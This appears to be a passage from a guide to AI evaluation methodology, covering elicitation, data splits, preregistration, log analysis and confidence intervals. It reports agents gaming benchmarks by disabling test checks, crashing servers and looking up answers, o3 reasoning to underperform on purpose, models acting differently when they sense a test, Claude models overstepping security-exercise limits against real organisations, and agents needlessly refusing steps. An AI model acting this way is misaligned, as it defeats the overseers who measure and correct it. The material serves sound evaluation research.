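Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows the ability researchers want to measure. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body, does this. Besides better prompts, its techniques include giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing in training would. A tester who skips them may report that a model can't do something that a skilled user would soon get it to do. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

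But elicitation involves trying many things and keeping what scores well, and the tester shouldn't do this on the items that will produce the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance of July 2026 recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five items, for reading the model's answers by hand and trying things out.
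- **Tuning set:** 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** 20–30% of the items, for the final score. Nobody looks at these during tuning.

The cost is a less precise score. If the tester has 200 items and keeps a quarter of them for the evaluation set, only 50 remain. A score of 70% then has a margin of

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, compared with about 6 if all 200 items counted. A result of 70% ± 13 is too vague for most decisions.

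The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, though, and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A tester who only wants to compare three prompts could tune on 50 items and keep 150 for the final test, which brings the margin down to about 7 points. The tester might choose a slightly worse prompt, but the final score will still be a fair estimate for the prompt chosen. The contract firm could do even better by asking the paralegal to find the dates in more of its 12,000 contracts.

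Testers who can't get more items can randomly split the ones they have many times, each time choosing the best prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, and then average the scores. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a version called SIREN and proved that its confidence intervals are valid for large samples. SIREN still needs items that weren't used to write the prompts, so it makes better use of a separate evaluation set but doesn't remove the need for one.

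SIREN also averages over a shortlist of prompts instead of picking one, giving each prompt a weight that rises with its score. With the setting in the main experiments, the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts that score 70% and 80% would get weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%, for an estimate of about 75%, even though people would use the second prompt. A different setting puts more weight on the top-scoring prompt, which better suits a tester who wants to know how well that prompt works.

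### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts, each on a separate set of 100 items, and that all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so some prompts will look better than others by luck. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score is inflated on average:

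inflation = σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard error and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54, so the winner's expected score is

0.70 + 0.046 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77

The tester would report 77% and believe that tuning had added 7 points. On new items, the winning prompt would score about 70% again.

The inflation is smaller if all the prompts run on the same 100 items, because chance can then favor one prompt over another only on items where their results differ. The same is true in a paired comparison of two models. The last column of the table assumes that for any two prompts, one is right and the other wrong on about 8% of the items.

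| Prompts tried | Expected best score, separate items | Expected best score, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 77% | 73% |
| 100 | 81% | 75% |

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases the score, even if the model was never trained on those items.

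In practice some prompts really are better. If the real differences between the ten prompts are as large as the differences due to luck, the winner will score about 10 points above the average prompt, and about 5 of those points will be real. So tuning is worth doing, but the tester needs new items to measure how much of the improvement is real.

### Preregistration

The three-way split prevents tuning from inflating scores, but a tester can still choose the metric, comparison or analysis after seeing which one gives the result they like most. Preregistration means writing these choices down before collecting the data and storing the plan somewhere that records the date. Most countries require preregistration for clinical trials, and many psychology journals encourage it.

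*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a detailed six-phase procedure for AI. The table applies the phases to the firm's choice between its current model and the vendor's.

| Phase | What the evaluator does | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the criteria for success, the resources and the risks | Decide to switch if the new model is 5 points better |
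| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the methods and the analysis | Plan to run both models on the same 310 contracts, after tuning five prompts for each on other contracts |
| 3. Project plan | Sets a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan | Send the plan to the purchasing manager and store a dated copy |
| 4. Data collection | Checks the data, runs a pilot and then the full test | Try a few spare contracts, then run all 310 |
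| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, does the planned analysis and checks its assumptions | Calculate the difference, and mark any other findings as unplanned |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and adds a final report that explains any departures from the plan | Decide, and note what changed and why |

The evaluator can go back to an earlier phase at any time. For example, an evaluator who finds no suitable benchmark in the second phase may have to rethink the goals. The first phase separates the purpose of the project from its technical objectives, because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying why they want to know.

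The evidence that preregistration helps comes from other fields, where it tends to reduce false positives. Carro and colleagues give six worked examples, but five apply the protocol to finished studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows that planning in advance leads to a better evaluation. Cheating is also easy, because a test of a language model may take only minutes and a dishonest evaluator could run it before registering the plan. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which would be awkward for someone who already has the results. But they also allow private registration, which offers outsiders less protection.

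Carro and colleagues argue that most of the work of planning in advance has to happen at some point, and that doing it early can reveal problems such as having too few items for the planned analysis. This is their reply to the common complaint that planning takes too much work at the start. They accept that the protocol is a poor fit for very rushed evaluations and for routine ones with settled methods.

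The plan may change as long as the evaluator records the changes, since preregistration only shows which decisions came before the data and which came after. This answers the more serious objection, that nobody can fix exploratory work in advance. The firm doesn't know which prompts will work until it has tried some, and its plan should use what it learns. Carro and colleagues still consider the protocol unsuitable for purely exploratory analyses, but most evaluations are only partly exploratory. The firm can register a procedure without knowing its outcome, such as "write five prompts for each model, choose the best on the tuning set, and run it once on the evaluation set". For decisions it can't plan this way, the firm can follow the International Network's advice to record what changed in each iteration, why, and how it affected the results.

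This reply works well for changes during tuning, but less well once someone has seen the final scores. Suppose the vendor's model gets 82% on the evaluation set, and the firm then rewrites the prompt and gets 88%. If the firm includes an honest note about the change, readers will know to distrust the 88%, but they won't know how much too high it is. To find out, the firm has to test the new prompt on contracts it hasn't used yet.

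## Running the tests and checking the records

The contract firm now has a registered plan, a tuned prompt for each model and 310 contracts that it hasn't used for tuning. Much of what can still go wrong won't show in the final score. For example, a provider may run a weakened copy of the model, or the model may find the paralegal's answers in a shared folder. The firm therefore has to check the set-up before the run and read some of the records afterwards.

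### The state of the model

A model's name isn't enough to identify what the firm tested.

| What to record | How it could affect the firm's test |
|---|---|
| Exact version | A provider may put a new model behind an old name |
| Provider | Two companies may run the same open model with different limits on the length of a text |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Both can change the dates that the model gives |
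| Memory of earlier prompts | A date from one contract could turn up in the answer about the next |
| Updates during the test | The last 100 contracts may go to a different model from the first 100 |
| Safeguards, on or off | A filter may block a contract for hazardous chemicals |

Some chatbots carry notes from one conversation to the next. The firm should turn this memory off, because the usual formulas assume independent trials. If the developer might update the model during the test, the firm can run the first 20 contracts again at the end. If far more dates differ between those two runs than when the firm runs the same prompt twice in a row, the model has probably changed.

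An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero. At that setting the program always takes the most probable token, but the probabilities can vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer will typically calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. The number of requests a provider processes together can change the order in which its chips add the same numbers. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

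*Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidelines for the public test collection Inspect Evals, recommends fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. This makes the tester's own shuffling repeatable but doesn't affect how the provider batches requests. The tester still has to run each item several times to find out how much the answers vary.

A degraded model is a more serious problem. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits, makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes worse. A wrong chat template can also do damage. The template adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and if they are wrong, the model receives text in a format it wasn't trained on. It may still write fluent answers, so the fault is easy to miss. The International Network warns that such faults are hard to detect from average scores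 and are a particular risk for testers who run a model on their own machines.

It advises testers to compare results on the exploratory items with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. But it suggests only two to five items for that set, which is enough to reveal only a model that barely works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a published score of 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 85 items. The firm has no published score for its own contracts, but it could send the same contracts through two providers and compare the dates.

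### The pilot and the full run

A pilot is a small run to check that everything works before the tester spends money on the full one. Inspect Evals suggests including a "gold solver", a stand-in program that always submits the right answer. If it scores less than 100%, the scoring or the software is at fault. A second stand-in that always gives a wrong date should score zero. The tester can then have a capable model attempt a few items, measure how many steps, tokens and seconds they take, and set limits that don't cut off good work.

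Inspect Evals also advises testers to let most errors stop the program. If 10 of the firm's 310 requests time out and the program records each one as a wrong answer, the score could fall by about 3 points, which is more than half of the 5-point difference the firm is looking for. The tester should also use one exact version of a public dataset throughout, because its owners may correct items later, as Epoch AI did with many of the FrontierMath problems.

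The International Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the results look right, then starting the full run. The firm's plan should already cover trials that don't finish. Dropping them is harmless if a power cut stopped them at random. But if the longest contracts are the most likely to hit a time limit, dropping the unfinished trials removes the hardest items and raises the score.

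For every trial, the firm should keep the full prompt, the full answer, any tool use and its results, and what the grader received and decided. The International Network adds the model version, provider, settings and test code version to this list. It also asks for a label giving each run's purpose, such as debugging, tuning or final test. Without labels, someone may later mistake a lucky tuning run for the final result.

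Keeping complete records takes more care with agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software that gives it tools, and partly from the provider. A tester who saves only the benchmark's part can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it.

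### Log analysis

A transcript is the record of one trial, and log analysis means searching transcripts systematically for patterns. A pass rate doesn't show how an agent worked. Two agents with the same pass rate may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, as Wynne and Ududec (2025) observe in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for analysing logs. The researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several other organisations. Their running example is Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles that each agent attempted ten times.

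1. Define the purpose. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust the evaluation.
2. Prepare a database. They removed incomplete runs and put the settings into a standard form.
3. Explore the logs. The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.
4. Refine the question. "Can we trust the evaluation?" became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
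5. Develop a scanner, which is a program or a model that looks for the pattern. A search for words such as "sorry" had missed many refusals, so they had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels. It chose the right category for 99% of 400 samples.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that agents refused.

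The 99% is encouraging, but a single researcher supplied the labels. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and called the puzzle unsolvable. They widened one category to include this and tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A new set would have been a fairer check, as it would be for any revised grader.

A tester can't read thousands of transcripts, so it matters which ones they pick. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, trials that nearly ran out of time or tokens, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones. The firm could read every contract on which the two models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

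### A result that changed

Kirgis and colleagues show how much reading transcripts can matter. They examined 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues also used. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did worse. Model graders read the instructions, the transcript and the reference answer, but not the original verdict, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

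A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance of five successes in five trials) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing any 25 tasks with such low scores would nearly double the average, so the rise alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty. The evidence for the faults comes from the check by hand and from another group, which had already reported many of them without Kirgis and colleagues knowing. The agents might not average 40.0% if someone repaired the 25 tasks, because those tasks may be harder than the others. To find out, a tester would have to repair them and run them again.

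Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the transcripts also showed that simulated customers who pressed for an exception persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, even though log analysis is expensive and a tester with a fixed budget might prefer to run more items. A long transcript can run to a million tokens. They are clearly right about the airline test, because more trials on the faulty tasks would only have measured the faults more precisely. They also concede that model graders can misread transcripts, so the method needs human checks.

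### Cheating

An agent may find a way to pass that the tester didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of the answer during the test, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Contamination of the training data is a separate problem. They searched CAISI's own past evaluations and found these examples:

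| Test | What some models did | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of using the specified vulnerability | At least 4.8% |

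To get these rates, CAISI gave several reviewer models each transcript, a rubric and the intended solution. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Hamin and Edelman call the rates lower bounds because reviewers can miss cases. But reviewers can also flag honest work, so the rates are lower bounds only if such false alarms are rare.

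The first three rates are too small to matter for most comparisons, but 4.8% could easily reverse a ranking if one model cheats and its rival doesn't. How the tester treats the cheating also affects the score. Suppose that a model passes 300 of 500 trials, 24 of them by cheating:

| Treatment of the 24 trials | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 60.0% |
| Drop them | 58.0% |
| Count them as failures | 55.2% |

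CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests dropping cases of cheating if they are rare and building a check into the scoring if they are common. Neither method shows whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating, but the tester can find out by closing the loophole and running the tasks again.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST's *Background* argues that only the tester's intention matters for the validity of a measurement, although a model's willingness to ignore instructions is important in its own right. Cheating also penalises models that keep to the spirit of the task. NIST cites a case in which models' performance fell by about 15% after the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

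The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST describes a study that made benchmark tasks impossible to do honestly, in which more capable models generally cheated more. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no relation between cheating and capability, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible instead. The difference may come from the tasks, since a more capable model is better able to find a way to cheat when cheating is the only way to pass. Either way, a tester can't assume that a new model will behave like the last one.

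CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its security tests, models can install software and visit a short list of sites. It has also rewritten its rules, because some were missing and others were too strict. One prompt had banned looking up further details of a vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. Rules this strict can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI therefore recommends stating all the rules that the tester will enforce, and no others.

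A simpler precaution is to keep the paralegal's list of dates off the shared drive if the firm's model can open files there.

### When a model notices the test

A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt or the environment suggests that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer them wrongly on purpose.

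Scanners can count a model's remarks about being tested, and the International Network asks testers to report them with the results. The count is only a minimum, because a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them. A tester who finds no mention of a test in 400 transcripts therefore can't conclude that the model never recognized one. The International Network describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open line of research.

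A tester can learn more by running the same tasks with and without an obvious cue that they are tests than by searching transcripts for remarks about being tested. If a model breaks the rules in 2% of trials with the cue and 8% without it, the cue probably matters, even if no transcript mentions it. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

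A recent AISI test shows how this problem can affect a comparison between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a security exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested. If the models behaved better because they realised this, a lower rate in the test would be no reason to expect a lower rate in ordinary use.

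### When the environment differs from its description

The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in the AISI exercise, but Claude models got it by accident in four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

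No run with the connection measures what a model can do in a closed network, even if the model did nothing wrong, because it could have found help outside. These runs are also harder to interpret as evidence of how a model treats real people, since a model that believed its instructions would have expected no real victims. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a full excuse. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed its operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

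Log analysis can also miss such incidents if the review leaves out some transcripts. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in six of them, as TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports. But it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

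Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe. Recovering the known cases is a useful check, but there were only four, and a scan that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. It takes much less work to test the environment before the run by having a script inside it try to reach an outside address.

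The second case comes from AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI also disclosed a setup error, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The models had no login details but started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, much like an intruder who already has a foothold.

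| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| With a foothold, it can take over this network when nobody is defending it | Yes |
| It is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, provided that both had the same extra access |
| It can break into the network from outside | No, because no run started there |
| A member of the public could use it this way | No, because AISI had switched off the safeguards |

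More runs wouldn't have helped with the third claim. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, but only on the network as AISI actually set it up.

A fault that makes a test easier weakens the evidence from successes, but it can strengthen the evidence from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, so it would probably have failed without it, at least with the same time and prompts. A fault that makes a test harder, such as a missing tool, makes a success stronger evidence and a failure weaker evidence.

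AISI says that its results support OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical". One criterion for the rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. The setup error weakens this argument because it gave the models access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. The result still isn't reassuring, since real intruders can gain access in other ways, such as with a stolen password. In its next version of the network, AISI plans to test models with and without the extra access, which will show how much of their success depended on it.

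## Analysing scores and their uncertainty

Once the contract firm has checked its records, it has a file of right and wrong answers. Calculating the average score is easy, but working out how far off it could be is harder because that depends on what the average is supposed to describe.

### Accuracy on these items or on all such items

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy (on exactly these items) and generalized accuracy (on the population they came from), but with different margins of error.

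Suppose a tester runs K trials on each of n items. Let B be the variance between items, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to another. Let W be the variance within items, which measures how much single trials on the same item vary, on average. The variance of the average score is then

B/n + W/(nK) for generalized accuracy

W/(nK) for benchmark accuracy

B drops out of the second formula because anyone who repeated the test would use the same items. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin is about twice the standard error. For a model with 70% accuracy, B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, the standard errors are:

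| Design | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 trial each | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 200 items, 10 trials each | 0.028 | 0.0055 |
| 2,000 items, 1 trial each | 0.010 | 0.0055 |

Running ten trials instead of one cut the error for the fixed set by two thirds, but the error for the population by only about 14%. Only adding items could bring the population error below 0.027, however many trials were run.

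Extra trials are therefore worth running if the tester cares only about these items, which is unusual. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Extra trials are also worth running if W is large compared with B. Suppose the firm's model always gets 80% of contracts right and gets the others right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05, and running five trials per contract instead of one reduces the margin for the archive from 4.2 points to 3.1. If the model instead always got the same 90% of contracts right and the rest wrong, its accuracy would still be 90%, but W would be zero and extra trials would not reduce the margin.

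To tell B and W apart, the tester needs at least two trials per item, though a pilot is enough. If an item's share of successes is p, its within-item variance is about p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), and W is the average over the items. B is the variance of the items' shares minus W/K. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per item is then

K = √(W/B × cost of a new item / cost of a trial)

With the values in the table, and if a new item costs 20 times as much as a trial, the best number of trials per item is about three. If a new item costs no more than a trial, one trial per item is best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a case where items accounted for about 80% of the variance. In that case, running everything three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a pilot to divide the same budget between items,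 prompts and repeats.

Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because subtracting one score from the other cancels much of B but not the randomness in the answers. Wang works this out for two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers a different set of questions once, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. If both answer the same questions once, the threshold falls to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

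With repeated trials, it is a mistake to treat 200 items with ten trials each as 2,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.010 instead of 0.028. It is also a mistake to lower the temperature to make the answers vary less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the total variance is 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer and gets the same half of the questions right every time. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. A score from one trial per item is therefore no more precise than before, and further trials no longer improve it.

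### NIST's mixed models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has difficult reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. They compared three ways of calculating intervals, with these results on GPQA-Diamond:

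| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all questions | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Formulas that use repeated trials on each question | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could truthfully say that its model beats a rival on GPQA-Diamond without having good evidence that it would do so on similar questions.

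A mixed model is a regression that treats some effects as fixed and others as random draws. For right-or-wrong answers, a simple one is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ − bᵢ + gₘᵢ

- p is the chance that language model m gets item i right in one trial. The left side is the log-odds of p, which is 0 for a chance of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. It can take any value, so the equation never predicts a chance below 0 or above 100%.
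- θₘ is the language model's ability. This is a fixed effect, because the tester wants to know about these particular language models.
- bᵢ is the item's difficulty. This is a random effect, because the items are a sample. The regression assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and estimates how wide it is.
- gₘᵢ is how much better the item suits this language model than its general ability and the item's difficulty would suggest. It is also a random draw.

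Without the last term, this is the formula that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, with the bell curve added. The tester gets generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole curve. The result can differ a lot from the accuracy on a typical item. For example, if θ is 2.2, the standard deviation of the difficulties is 2 and the last term is zero, the language model has a 90% chance on an item of average difficulty but an average accuracy of only 80%, because hard items lower the average more than easy items raise it.

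The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for the 22 language models. Questions that their writers had labelled "expert" had about the same median difficulty as those labelled hard undergraduate. This may be because people and language models find different questions hard, or because the labels are wrong. The estimates can also identify questions to check by hand, because if nearly all the models fail a question that looks easy, the answer key may be wrong.

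NIST also separated the variance between questions from the variance within each question for two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models' results on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, varied less within each question and more between questions than their results on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. A tester who can afford extra trials should therefore run them on "Formal Fallacies", and should write more questions for "Penguins in a Table".

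Mixed models aren't always worth the trouble. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the NIST report, recommends them mainly when the benchmark isn't very large, when there are many language models, or when the evaluator wants to know about item difficulty and sources of variation.

### Items that share a source

A tester can calculate how much information is lost when items share a source, such as a passage or a supplier. If there are m items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same source, the variance of the average grows by the factor

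design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the paralegal had picked 20 suppliers at random and taken ten contracts from each, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect would be 5.5, so the 200 contracts would give about as much precision as 36 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 4.2 points to nearly 10. If the paralegal draws 200 contracts at random from the whole archive, the usual formula holds for the archive, even if many of them share a supplier. But it would still understate the margin for contracts from new suppliers.

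When Miller corrected for shared sources with Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, both reading tests. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it grew from 0.86 points to 1.62. The 2,500 questions were therefore worth about 700. The correction adds up how scores within a source vary together:

SE² = (usual SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

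The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same source, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score.

This works badly with few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates of school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a correction similar to Miller's, raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates contain too little information about how templates differ.

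Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from other data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. Those intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated samples, but the same method failed for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a public benchmark, the other data may already be available. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the design effect for a typical new one. On that benchmark, 40 tasks from only two of the 12 code repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn from all 12.

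Items aren't always labelled with their source. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence of dependence among items in the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A tester who writes new items should record where each one came from, since this is much harder to reconstruct later.

### Intervals for small tests

The contract collection behind the public expiry-clause test has only 510 documents, and labelling it cost an estimated $2 million, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual bell-curve interval for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With 20 items, such an interval can extend above 100%.

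The Wilson interval is a better choice and almost as easy to calculate. With p̂ as the share correct and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the score the model would have with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so the interval includes scores below 100% even when the model answers every question correctly.

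| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |

Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the usual interval is fine for large samples of independent items. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how large the sample must be, and that the alternatives are no worse for large samples. Since standard software can also calculate the alternatives, there seems to be little reason to prefer the usual interval.

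The evidence is less settled for comparing two models on the same small set of items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. But in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage in simulations with 15 to 100 items, and ran much faster. This interval adds two imaginary items, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does. Suppose that, out of 50 contracts, there are six that only the vendor's model gets right and two that only the current model gets right. The vendor's model leads by 8 points, and the interval runs from about −4 to +19.

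Both studies warn against using the bootstrap for samples this small. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tester's own results, so it can't account for cases that the sample happens to lack.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons between equally good models. Four models make six pairs, and if the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. They aren't independent, because each model appears in three pairs. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the chance was 19%, which is still far too high.

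The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good) has to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

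Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards, with either correction method. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairs formed by nine models, using their published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three would have been significant without correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. The results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired test might find some of these three gaps significant.

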